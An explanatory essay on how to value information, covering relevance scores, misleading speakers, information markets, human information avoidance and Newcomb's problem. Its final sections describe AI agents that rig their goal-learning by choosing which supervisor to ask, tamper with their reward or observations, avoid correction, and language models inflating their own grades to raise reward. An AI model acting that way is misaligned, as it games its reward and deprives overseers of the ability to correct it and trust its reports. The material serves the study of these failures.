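Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, define the cost of uncertainty, which equals the value of perfect information and suggests a better repair. For the robot this cost is now 6, and it falls to 0 once the robot knows the pump's condition, whatever that condition is. If the robot scores each answer by how much it reduces this cost, "sound" and "cracked" both get 6. The bonus gets 0 because it raises the robot's expected utility by the same amount with or without full knowledge.

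| Answer | Change | VSI | Absolute change | Reduction in cost of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is sound | +8 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| It is cracked | −2 | 30 | 2 | 6 |
| It rattles | −2 | 12.2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| It does not rattle | +3.1 | 0 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| The operator will pay the bonus | +2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| The operator will not pay it | −2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

This score also averages to the value of the question. It counts the benefit of confirmation and leaves out windfalls, but it can still be negative. A high reading on test B raises the probability of a crack from 0.2 to 0.3, so the robot rightly shuts the pump down. But the pump still has a 0.7 chance of being sound, in which case the robot misses a gain of 10. The cost of uncertainty therefore rises from 6 to 0.7 × 10 = 7, and the reading scores −1.

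### The same choice for beliefs

Entropy reduction has the same fault. An agent whose only act is to report its probabilities, and which earns Bernardo's logarithmic reward for them, expects to earn more the surer it is, so an answer that makes it less sure is bad news. Van Rooy shows that for this agent the change in best expected reward is the entropy reduction and the VSI is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the two measures of belief are special cases of the two utility scores.

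Test B, which gives a low or a high reading with equal probability, shows the parallel:

| Result | Change | VSI | Entropy reduction (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low reading | +4 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.05 |
| High reading | −2 | 2 | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

As with the rattle, entropy reduction penalises the result that raises doubt and divergence does not, but their averages agree.

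The match with entropy reduction depends on van Rooy leaving out a term, *B*(*t*), that Bernardo's reward may include. This term depends on the true answer but not on the report. If the forecaster gets an extra reward whenever the pump turns out to be sound, evidence that the pump is sound raises its best expected reward by more than the entropy reduction, just as news of the bonus raises the robot's. The match with divergence holds even with this term included, because VSI compares the old report with the new one and the term is the same for both.

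Frankel and Kamenica show that this pairing is quite general. They call a measure of the information in a piece of news valid if it equals the VSI of that news in some decision problem. They prove that a measure is valid if and only if it meets three conditions:

- News that leaves the agent's probabilities unchanged scores zero.
- No news scores below zero.
- The expected total score from two observations is the same whichever comes first.

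For each valid measure of information, there is exactly one measure of uncertainty whose expected fall equals the expected information from any observation. Divergence pairs with entropy, and the robot's VSI pairs with its cost of uncertainty. If an agent mixes the pairs, for example by measuring information by divergence and uncertainty by variance, the expected information and the expected fall in uncertainty will generally differ.

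### Paying for single answers

Even if all these scores have the same average, the choice between them matters when someone has to judge a single piece of news that has already arrived. Frankel and Kamenica's examples include a media outlet picking its main headline, a journal editor deciding whether to publish a paper, and a buyer whose payment depends on what the information turned out to be.

Suppose the pump's owner pays an inspector after seeing each result. In money terms, VSI is the most the owner could have paid without regretting the purchase, which is 30 for "cracked" and 0 for "sound", an average of 6 per inspection. Under the change score, the inspector would earn 8 for finding a sound pump and owe 2 for finding a crack, so an inspector free to keep quiet would report only the good results.

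Scoring answers by VSI also gives the seller a reason to report every pump as cracked. Frankel and Kamenica set this problem aside by assuming that the buyer can verify what the seller reveals. They ask instead whether the seller has a reason to delay information or release it in pieces.

Some reasonable-looking payment rules do give the inspector a reason to run extra tests that leave the owner knowing no more. Suppose the owner pays according to how far each result moves the probability of a crack, in either direction. A full inspection would earn 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 on average. An inspector who ran test B first would earn 0.1 for it and then an average of 0.3 for the full inspection, or 0.4 in total, though the owner would learn no more than from the full inspection alone. If the owner pays by VSI instead, test B earns 1 and the inspection after it earns 5, which adds up to the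 same 6 as the inspection alone.

Frankel and Kamenica prove that this holds in general. If a payment is never negative and is zero when beliefs don't change, it sometimes rewards delay unless it is a valid measure of information. Even a valid measure leaves the seller indifferent about timing. Any payment that made the seller strictly prefer to reveal one thing promptly would also make the seller prefer to delay something else.

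Training a program by rewarding each search for what it found also involves scoring answers one at a time, and these scores can be noisy. Over many pumps, the inspections average 6 under every score except the absolute change. Over ten pumps, there is an 11% chance that none is cracked, in which case the average would be 0 under VSI and 8 under the signed change. The standard deviation of a single result is 12 for VSI, 4 for the signed change, and zero for the reduction in the cost of uncertainty, which is 6 every time.

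Frankel and Kamenica consider a similar problem, in which someone estimates the value of a source of information by averaging scores over its past results. They show that if the estimate has to be right on average and can never be negative, the score has to be VSI. For the pump inspections, the second requirement selects the noisiest of the three scores, even though the requirement seems harmless because information of this kind can't have negative expected value.

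### What a helpful speaker should say

The scores are more harmful when a speaker uses them to decide what to tell someone else. Suppose a mechanic has examined the pump, wants to help the robot, and has time to tell it only one true thing.

Suppose first that the pump is sound but rattles, as one in ten sound pumps does. "It is sound" has a VSI of 0 and "it rattles" has a VSI of 12.2, so a mechanic who maximises VSI will mention the rattle. The robot will then shut down a sound pump and miss a gain of 10. Now suppose the pump is cracked but silent. A mechanic who maximises the change score will say that it isn't rattling (+3.1) rather than that it is cracked (−2), and the robot will run the pump and lose 30. Maximising the absolute change leads to the same loss, because 3.1 is more than 2.

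So VSI has a bias too, towards remarks that change the hearer's mind. Benz brings out the faults of all three scores with a visitor to Amsterdam who wants to buy an Italian newspaper. There is a 2/3 chance that the station has one and a 1/3 chance that the Palace does, and the visitor doesn't mind where it comes from. If the two chances are independent and finding a newspaper is worth 1, the scores for four possible replies are:

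| Reply | VSI | Change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are some at the station | 0 | +1/3 | 1/3 |
| There are some at the Palace | 1/3 | +1/3 | 1/3 |
| There are some at both | 0 | +1/3 | 1/3 |
| There are none at the station | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |

The first three replies are equally useful, because each guarantees that the visitor finds a newspaper. VSI is positive only for the second, since the visitor was already heading for the station. The change score treats those three alike but penalises the warning in the fourth, even though it may be the most helpful thing a speaker who knows nothing else can say.

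The absolute change does well on these four replies, so Benz adds a case where it fails. Because of a strike, the station is now only slightly more likely than the Palace to have Italian newspapers. A shop that has received foreign newspapers is much more likely to have Italian ones. The speaker knows that the Palace has received British newspapers but no Italian ones.

Suppose the Palace has received foreign newspapers, but no Italian ones. "The Palace has received foreign newspapers" is then true but misleading. If it raises the visitor's estimate of the chance that the Palace has an Italian newspaper from 40% to 80%, while the estimate for the station stays at 50%, the remark scores 0.3 on all three measures, even though it sends the visitor to the wrong shop. "The Palace has no Italian newspapers" scores 0 on all three.

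### Could a better score avoid misleading people?

In a later paper, Benz argues that a score that depends only on the hearer's decision problem cannot solve this problem. Benz compares two speakers. One knows only that the Palace has received foreign newspapers, and ought to say so. The other knows that these newspapers are British. British newspapers come through a separate delivery service that strikes rarely affect, so their arrival is not evidence about Italian newspapers. The second speaker should not mention "foreign newspapers", because the phrase would raise the visitor's hopes for no good reason.

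The visitor has the same probabilities, acts and utilities in both cases, so any score computed from these must give "foreign newspapers" the same value in both, and silence the same value in both. If the remark scores higher than silence, the second speaker will mislead the visitor, and if it scores lower, the first speaker will withhold useful news. Adding the reply "British newspapers" doesn't help, because it leaves each shop's chances unchanged and so should score the same as silence.

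Benz also proves that any suitable score will sometimes make a speaker mislead. A suitable score has to meet three conditions. Two remarks must score equally if each act has the same expected utility after one as after the other. A remark that changes which act is best must score higher than silence. A more specific remark must never score lower than a less specific one.

Strictly, the proof shows that no score meets all three conditions, because "foreign" must score higher than silence, "British" must score at least as high as "foreign", and "British" must score the same as silence. The comparison of the two speakers still holds because it doesn't need the third condition, but it applies only to speakers who have to choose among these replies. A speaker free to make any true remark might find one that scores higher and happens to send the hearer to the right place.

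### Choosing the reply by the act it leads to

Benz's remedy is for the speaker to reason backwards from what the hearer will do:

1. For each true reply, work out which act the hearer would choose after hearing it.
2. Calculate the expected utility of that act using the speaker's own probabilities.
3. Give a reply with the highest result.

If the pump is sound but rattling, "it rattles" leads the robot to shut it down, which the mechanic knows is worth 0. "It is sound" leads the robot to run it, which is worth 10, so the mechanic says it is sound. If the pump is cracked but silent, "it isn't rattling" leads to a loss of 30 and "it is cracked" leads to 0, so the mechanic reports the crack. The remark about the bonus does no better than saying nothing, because neither affects what the robot does.

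If the hearer would share the speaker's beliefs after learning everything the speaker knows, a good reply always exists, because the speaker can say all of it and the hearer will then choose the act the speaker considers best. The speaker can use the method to find a shorter reply that works as well.

Scoring an answer by its utility requires the speaker to know what the hearer believes. In one of Benz's examples, the speaker learns that the Palace has Italian newspapers and knows that the station uses the same supplier. The visitor would much rather go to the station but thinks the two places have different suppliers. If the speaker mentions only the Palace, the visitor will go there, although the station very probably has the newspapers too.

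In another example, the speaker knows that a man named van den Berg delivered the newspapers that morning. The speaker learns nothing from this about where the Italian ones are, but the visitor can work it out from the name. The best reply is then to say who delivered the newspapers.

### What hearers can infer

Benz also examines whether a relevance score can explain what hearers infer from a reply. On one theory, hearers assume that speakers say the most relevant thing they know, so anything more relevant left unsaid must be false. Benz tests this with the example of a shopper who asks where to buy Argentine wine. The clerk knows that two supermarkets in the building sell it, a Kaiser's and an Edeka, but mentions only the Kaiser's. The shopper infers that the Kaiser's sells the wine.

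Mentioning the Edeka would have been equally relevant, and the shopper would have inferred that the Edeka sells the wine. On the theory, this means that "the Edeka doesn't sell it" is more relevant than the remark about the Edeka. The remarks about the two shops are equally relevant, so it is also more relevant than the remark about the Kaiser's. A shopper who hears only about the Kaiser's should therefore conclude that the Edeka sells the wine too, but nobody would draw that conclusion.

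VSI does better if the hearer applies it after the reply. Benz uses Paul Grice's example, in which a passer-by tells a stranded motorist who needs petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The motorist now plans to walk there. News that the garage was closed would change that plan, so it has a positive VSI given what the motorist has just heard. A helpful, well-informed passer-by would not have sent the motorist to a closed garage, so the motorist can infer that it is open. But this score depends on what the speaker has already said, so the speaker can't have used it to decide what to say.

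### Speakers with other aims

Benz assumes that the speaker wants what the hearer wants. Van Rooy uses a problem from the economist John Geanakoplos to show what can happen when that assumption fails. There are three equally likely states. A risky act gives the hearer utilities of −2, 3 and −2 in states 1, 2 and 3, and a safe act always gives 0. The hearer should choose the safe act, since the risky one has an expected utility of −1/3.

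The speaker knows the state and wants the hearer to take the risky act in every case. The speaker says "1 or 2" in state 1, "it is 2" in state 2, and "2 or 3" in state 3. All three replies are true, and a hearer who takes them at face value will choose the risky act each time. The replies score 0.5, 3 and 0.5 by either VSI or the change, an average of 1.33, but the hearer actually loses an average of 1/3.

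The averages no longer measure the actual benefit because the replies overlap and the hearer ignores how the speaker chooses among them. A hearer who knows the speaker's strategy can infer that "1 or 2" means state 1, and will stick to the safe act. The replies then amount to three mutually exclusive answers, so asking can't be harmful on average.

Franke, de Jager and van Rooij (2009), in *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict*, therefore distinguish relevance to the speaker's goals from relevance to the hearer's. They suggest that the two often coincide because people gain status by giving useful information, and others can check whether it was useful. So Benz's remedy applies fairly widely, but a hearer still needs some reason to think that a particular speaker shares the hearer's aims.

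### Judging information after seeing it

A buyer of information is in much the same position as Benz's visitor, because the seller knows more. Buyers also can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. One proposed market, the Information Bazaar, avoids this problem by having an LLM inspect the information and decide for the buyer whether to buy it.

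*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) compares the value of information before and after a buyer inspects it. After inspection, the value is the information's VSI minus its price. Before inspection, the buyer has to average that figure over everything the information might turn out to be. Inspection removes much of the buyer's ignorance, but the buyer may still lack other facts that would change its opinion of what it has read.

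Their example is a forecaster who earns the logarithmic reward and gives an event a probability of 0.1. A seller knows a persuasive claim that would raise this to 0.4, and context that would then lower it to 0.2. For this forecaster VSI is the divergence, so after inspection the claim alone is worth 0.45 bits, and the claim and context together only 0.06. A seller who receives the VSI will therefore sell the claim and leave out the context, even though the claim may be entirely true.

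A buyer who scores a claim using only what it learned from that claim will overrate any claim that moves its beliefs too far. The event could be welcome or unwelcome, so the fault here is unrelated to good news.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's solution for training AI models is to wait until all the information is in and then judge each piece by what it added. Judged from the final probability of 0.2, the claim that moved the forecast from 0.1 to 0.4 scores −0.07 bits, and the correction that moved it from 0.4 to 0.2 scores 0.13. The two still add up to 0.06, but now the correction earns the reward. In their scheme, copies of the same model take turns adding information until none of them expects to gain by adding more. A copy considering a misleading claim has to expect that the next one will earn a reward by correcting it.

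For markets, they propose letting the LLM that inspects an offer buy further information about it, and inspect that information in the same way, down to some fixed depth. The buyer must keep everything it learns. In their example, a buyer can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice. Sellers offer the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, and another seller offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer used the fact about boiling only to decide which of the other facts to buy, and then forgot it, it would eat the rice. They prove that, before the offers arrive, a buyer should expect to do at least as well with this procedure as with any other that bases each decision only on information the buyer has paid for and offers it has yet to choose among.

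The training scheme can still suppress a true answer. Suppose a piece of information that costs little to provide rightly favours option 1 over option 0, another low-cost piece seems to refute it, and the evidence against the refutation costs 100 to provide. If choosing correctly is worth only 1, providing that evidence is not worthwhile. The first copy can predict this, so it withholds the true information and the user chooses option 0. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss from such cases can never exceed the cost of defending the right answer, but in this example that cost is 100 times the value of choosing correctly.

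## When will an agent avoid bad news or arrange for good news?

An agent that averages over a question's possible answers normally has no reason to prefer questions with pleasant answers, whichever score it uses for each answer. It may prefer them if it cares about its own beliefs as well as about what happens, if its decision to ask is evidence about the answer, or if it can influence the answer.

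### Wanting to believe good news

Suppose the robot's designers make it value confidence for its own sake. On top of whatever the pump earns, the robot gets extra utility equal to 5 times the probability it gives to the pump being sound. This gives it no reason to avoid asking whether the pump is cracked, because asking doesn't change the expected extra utility. Before the robot asks, the extra utility is 5 × 0.8 = 4. If it asks, it will get 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, which also averages 4. Listening for a rattle gives the same average, so asking about the crack is still worth 6 and listening is still worth 2.2.

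The same holds for any question, because the agent's probabilities after hearing the answer average out to its present ones. A taste for good news is linear in probability if every extra percentage point of confidence is worth the same. Such a taste adds the same amount to the expected value of asking any question, and of asking nothing. The robot will be pleased to hear "sound" and disappointed to hear "cracked", but it can't expect asking to leave it more pleased, on average, than not asking.

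Whether an agent will avoid bad news or arrange for good news depends on whether it updates correctly on mutually exclusive answers. In Das's case of the sandalwood wall, inspecting the wall raises the agent's confidence in a belief whatever the wall is like. An agent whose utility rises linearly with that confidence would therefore want to inspect the wall just to become more confident.

If the extra utility isn't linear in the probability, it can affect the choice even when the agent updates correctly. Suppose the robot's extra utility is 5 times the square root of the probability, so that a given increase in probability adds more when the probability is low. The extra utility is then 4.47 now and would average 4 after the answer, which makes asking worth 0.47 less. If the extra utility is instead 5 times the square of the probability, it is 3.2 now and would still average 4 after the answer.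 The robot would then give up as much as 0.8 in utility for the answer, even if it had no decision to make.

Economists have used tastes like the square root to explain why people avoid medical tests and other useful information. Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler objected in 2006 that many such models predict too much avoidance. Someone with the square-root taste doesn't want the answer whether the probability of good news is 0.2 or 0.99, so if she avoids information when she expects the worst, she should also avoid it when she expects the best. People tend instead to look when they are hopeful. A curve that bends one way at low probabilities and the other way at high ones would escape the objection, but anyone who uses one has to explain why it bends that way.

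### Paying attention to the answer

Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, offer an explanation that works even if the taste for good news is linear. They assume that a belief affects someone's happiness only to the extent that she pays attention to it, and that learning something draws attention to it. More surprising news gets more attention, with surprise measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They also assume that uncertainty is unpleasant, and that it lowers her happiness by its entropy multiplied by the attention it receives.

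Their example is an employee deciding whether to read her manager's evaluation. Suppose a star employee thinks ratings of 1 and 2 are equally likely, and a struggling one thinks the same of −1 and −2. Each now gives the question an attention of 1. Reading the evaluation carries one bit of surprise, so suppose it raises attention to 2.

| | Happiness now | Average happiness after reading | Gain from less uncertainty | Gain from more attention | Total gain |
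|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star employee | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | +1 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| Struggling employee | −1.5 − 1 = −2.5 | 2 × (−1.5) = −3 | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The employees are equally curious, and neither expects the evaluation to change her average opinion of herself. But reading it makes the star think about something pleasant and the struggling employee think about something painful. The struggling employee will leave it unread unless the advice in it is worth more than 0.5 to her.

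Golman and colleagues call these two gains curiosity and motivated attention. They prove that the total demand for an answer is the sum of curiosity, motivated attention and the answer's instrumental value, which is roughly the value of information. In their theory, surprise wears off as people get used to the news. If the struggling employee's attention later falls back to 1, her happiness will average −1.5, which is better than the −2.5 she has now, so her decision not to look may be short-sighted even by her own standards.

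Sharot and Sunstein (2020), in *How People Decide What They Want to Know*, also propose three motives. They suggest that people estimate how information will affect their actions, feelings and understanding, then combine the estimates into a single value. Each effect can be positive or negative, so a person may reject an answer that would improve her decision because it would upset her more than it would help.

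Good's theorem doesn't cover people who care about what they know as well as what happens, and such people seem to be common. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein review many situations in which people turn down information that is free and could improve their choices. Some people decline a medical test even when all they have to do is tick a box while giving blood. In *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025) count delaying a test as avoidance, as well as refusing one.

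### What people will do for an answer

Golman and colleagues ran five online experiments that offered 2,361 participants information with no practical use. In one, 838 people tried to solve picture puzzles and could win $2 by solving three in a row. The last puzzle was hard, and 475 people failed it. After learning that they had lost the bonus, they could click a button to see the solution, but they didn't know how many clicks it would take.

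The puzzles came in different orders for two groups. In one group, most of those who failed the last puzzle had solved the other two, so that failure alone lost them the bonus. They clicked 5.68 times on average, and 25.4% made all ten clicks needed to see the solution. In the other group, most of those who failed the last puzzle had already failed another. They clicked 4.34 times on average, and 14.2% saw the solution. So higher stakes made people more curious even after the stakes were gone. Fewer people looked when they had to wait. In a second experiment, where five clicks were enough, 63.6% of those who could look at once saw the solution, compared with 37.7% of those who had to wait a day.

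Those answers were neither good nor bad news. To test whether people prefer good news, Golman and colleagues had 498 people take an easy or a hard test of recognising emotions in faces. Each person then saw two scores 20 points apart, one of them their own, and could find out which was theirs by doing a dull, unpaid three-minute task. Both scores were above average for some people and below average for others. People were more willing to do the task when they expected good news. This is a fair test of the theory because everyone had a similar amount to learn and nobody could use the answer.

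*Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information* reports a similar pattern for physical effort. Participants decided how hard to work for early news of a lottery result they couldn't change. The model that best fitted their choices included both the value of reducing uncertainty and an added value for good news over bad. According to *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking*, investors also check their portfolios more often when they expect gains, and monkeys prefer advance notice of a reward particularly when they expect a large one.

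### An agent that chooses what to believe

Artificial agents can show the same preference if their designers build it in. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, simulated agents that choose their beliefs instead of calculating them by Bayes' rule. After seeing some evidence, an agent adopts the belief with the highest total of:

- how pleasant the belief is
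- plus α times how well it explains the evidence
- minus λ times how far it is from the old belief, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence

If every belief is equally pleasant and α and λ are both 1, this gives the ordinary Bayesian answer. For Hyland and Albarracin's agents, pleasure instead rises linearly with the probability they give to a certain state. In the best belief, this preference multiplies the odds of the pleasant state by *e*^(1/λ), whatever the evidence. With α and λ both 1, an agent that starts out giving that state a 30% probability will move to about 54% after seeing evidence that favours neither state.

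In one simulation, the agent could choose between evidence for its favourite belief and evidence against it, and the favourable evidence would change its beliefs more. The agent chose the favourable evidence when λ, the penalty for changing its mind, was low, but chose the unfavourable evidence when λ was high enough. When the favourable evidence instead required the smaller change, the agent chose it at every value of λ. In another simulation, two agents with the same starting beliefs saw the same evidence but wanted to believe opposite things. Their beliefs ended up far apart when α or λ was low.

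These simulations are consistent with the result about averages, even though the taste in them is linear, because the agents don't update by Bayes' rule and they know which way each piece of evidence points before they choose it. A Bayesian agent that knew a report would favour the pump being sound would raise its confidence before reading it. The simulations show that wishful updating can produce a preference for agreeable evidence. Hyland and Albarracin say that experiments are needed to find out whether people's preferences arise in this way.

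### When asking is itself bad news

An agent that doesn't care about its beliefs can also avoid information if it chooses acts for what they indicate. Under evidential decision theory, an agent calculates the expected utility of an act using the probabilities it would have if it learned that it was going to perform that act. Under causal decision theory, it considers only what the act would cause. The two theories usually agree, but not on Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

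In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has set out two boxes. A clear box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whatever the agent chooses. By the evidential calculation, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The causal theorist replies that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box.

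*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adds an offer to look inside the opaque box before choosing. The predictor has already taken the agent's response to this offer into account. Once the agent has looked, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so even an evidential agent will take both boxes. Taking both gets it $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. But the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this and left the box empty. Looking is therefore worth about $11,000, while taking the opaque box without looking is worth $990,000. The evidential agent should decline to look, and would pay up to $979,000 to avoid it.

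The usual calculation of a question's value gives a different answer. An evidential agent that expects to decline the offer and take only the opaque box is almost sure that the box is full. If it used that probability to work out the value of looking, it would expect to see $1 million and end up with about $1,001,000. The calculation fails here because it treats each answer as just as likely whether or not the agent looks, when the box is probably full only if the agent doesn't look.

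Causal theorists think the refusal shows what is wrong with the evidential theory. Looking can't remove money from the box, so an agent that pays to avoid looking is paying to avoid a sign of something it can't change. The philosopher David Lewis called this managing the news. A causal agent has no need to do this because it will take both boxes whatever it sees, so looking neither helps nor harms it.

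The evidential theorist can reply that agents who decline to look usually leave with $1 million, while those who look usually leave with $1,000. A second reply is that causal decision theory also recommends refusing free information in some cases. One is the case described earlier of a psychologist who predicts which box a woman would pick. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives another, in which an agent can check the weather before choosing between a black box and a white one:

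- If a reliable predictor expected the agent to look out of the window, the black box contains $1 and the white box nothing.
- If the predictor expected the agent not to look, the white box contains $2 and the black box nothing.

Suppose a causal agent gives each prediction a probability of one half. If it doesn't check whether it is raining, it will choose the white box, which it now values at $1. If it does check, it will conclude that the predictor expected it to check, and choose the black box, which it now values at only 50 cents. It therefore refuses to check, even though the weather has nothing to do with the money.

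The second reply weakens the causal theorist's criticism, because refusing free information can't be a fault of the evidential theory alone. But whether the evidential agent is right to refuse in Newcomb's problem still depends on whether an agent should give any weight to a non-causal connection between its act and the money. An evidential agent could avoid the difficulty by committing itself in advance to taking only the opaque box, whatever it saw. The predictor would then have filled the box, and looking would be harmless but useless, because what the agent saw could no longer change its choice.

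### Asking whoever will set the easier goal

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision to look is only evidence of what is in the box, but an agent that learns its goals by asking people may be able to influence their answers directly. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, while trying to earn a high score.

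Suppose the robot doesn't know whether its goal is to fill a nearby tank, for a reward of 10, or a distant one, for a reward of 1. It will adopt whichever goal the supervisor it asks names. The day supervisor names the nearby tank 90% of the time and the night supervisor 30% of the time. The robot can expect a reward of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 if it asks the day supervisor and 3.7 if it asks the night supervisor. It would therefore give up as much as 5.4 in reward to ask the day supervisor, though neither supervisor is better informed about which tank needs filling.

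Armstrong and colleagues define two properties of learning processes that would prevent this:

- A learning process is *unriggable* if the average reward function that the agent can expect to learn is the same whatever the agent does. Otherwise it is riggable.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine how probable each reward function is, and the agent's experience matters only as evidence of those facts. Otherwise it is influenceable.

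Unriggability extends the rule about averages from ordinary beliefs to goals. The robot with two supervisors breaks this rule because its chance of ending up with the easy goal is 0.9 or 0.3, depending on whom it asks.

Their main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which career the first parent she asks recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor 1, because the banker's reward is easier to earn. The process has different properties depending on what she knows about her parents:

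| What the child knows | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, and either career is equally likely | No | No |
| Each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other | No | Yes |
| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

If her parents agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled. If they may disagree, the right career depends on whom she asks, so no fact about them determines it. If she also knows what each will say, she is choosing her own goal when she chooses whom to ask. She will ask her mother even if doing so lowers her reward by 1 under either reward function, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1.

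A process that is influenceable but unriggable can still produce very bad results. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side it plays, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, it can press a switch that reverses the goal, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that its goal will be a win for White is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent will press the switch.

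### Pointless questions and questions left unasked

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid. The money was one step north of the start, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1, and an agent that reached the money or the stethoscope had to stop there. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared an ordinary learning agent with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asked her.

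| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate of its reward | True reward | True reward of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

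In the first case, the agent wastes four moves on a question whose answer it already knows, because only hearing the answer will make "banker" its goal. In the second, it avoids bad news. Until it asks, its reward is an even mixture of the two goals, so the money is worth 5 to it. If it asked either parent, its goal would become the stethoscope, which is worth only 1. The agent can predict this answer, so it never asks. An agent that treated its goal as a fact to discover would go straight for the stethoscope.

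In the third case the agent asks the father because he is closer. The low true reward there depends partly on the decision to treat the mother as the authority. If the father had been the authority, the agent would have been right to ask him. The other two failures don't depend on that decision, because in the first case going straight to the money is better under both goals, and in the second the parents agree.

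The second agent in the table illustrates a remedy that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a fixed course of action and tell the agent to pursue whatever goal it would have learned by following that course. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a goal written on paper in an envelope. If the agent is told to pursue the goal that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own goal and put that in the envelope. It gains nothing by tampering if it is told instead to pursue the goal that *would* have been there if nobody had switched it on.

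The main drawback is that people may want to change the agent's goal later. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process that lets people change the goal while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to prevent rigging have to settle a great deal in advance. They also have to define what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. This approach makes it hard to combine two reasonable safety measures, preventing the agent from influencing its instructions and letting people correct them.

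There may also be no fixed human goal for the agent to discover. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose preferences change, partly because of what an AI does. The same outcome can then be good by a person's old preferences and bad by her new ones, and existing training methods may reward the AI for changing her preferences. The paper compares eight definitions of the AI's objective. Each either fails to prevent undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be practical.

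An AI can also influence a person's answer by controlling what she knows when she gives it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines interference as an action that leaves the human with less informative observations than another available action would. Influencing answers isn't always harmful. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes attempts to change how people express preferences, for example by training them to compare outcomes in a particular way, so that a learning program would interpret their choices correctly. These attempts were meant to make the answers match a known goal more closely, whereas the rigging agent changes the goal to suit itself.

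### Agents that alter their own observations

An agent may not need to influence anybody if it can change what its own sensors report. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined giving an agent a "delusion box", a program that rewrites its observations before they reach it. The agent decides what the program does. They considered four versions of AIXI, an idealised learning agent that is too powerful for any real computer to run:

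- An agent that seeks reward will set the box to report the maximum reward all the time.
- An agent that seeks a goal will set it to display whatever observations count as success.
- An agent that seeks to predict its observations will set it to produce something easy to predict.
- An agent that seeks knowledge will mostly leave the box alone, because it learns nothing from a message it wrote itself.

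The reward-seeking agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to use it. If its average reward without the box is *r*, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will start using the box once the probability that the box works exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, for example, the agent will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box works.

Ring and Orseau point out that this agent can replace only the reward signal and leave its other observations alone, so it doesn't have to ignore the truth, unlike the human struggling with a bad evaluation. If other things in the world can change its program, it has a reason to keep watching them, because a change might end its supply of reward. Ring and Orseau argue that under simplified conditions it will behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

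The demonstration program *AIXIjs* (2017) includes a simple version of the problem. An agent explores a grid in which one tile lets it replace every reward with the largest number the software can handle, about 10 quadrillion. An agent that only maximises reward has a strong incentive to go there. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a version that also involves learning a goal. An agent is supposed to find out whether people want it to collect rocks or diamonds, but it finds that it can get more reward by rewriting its own reward function and avoiding correction.

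Language models can learn to do something similar. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models to do a task and then grade their own work. In one condition, the grade was the reward, so a model could choose its own reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward depended on an outside measure of quality.

When Llama-3.1-8B's grade for its own work determined its reward, it earned about 0.95 out of 1 for one-sentence news summaries whose measured quality was only about 0.05. A version without self-grading reached a quality of about 0.20. Grades exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the inflation was overconfidence that occurred even without this incentive. The gap was smaller for tasks with clear answers. It was about 0.20 for judging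 whether film reviews were positive. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

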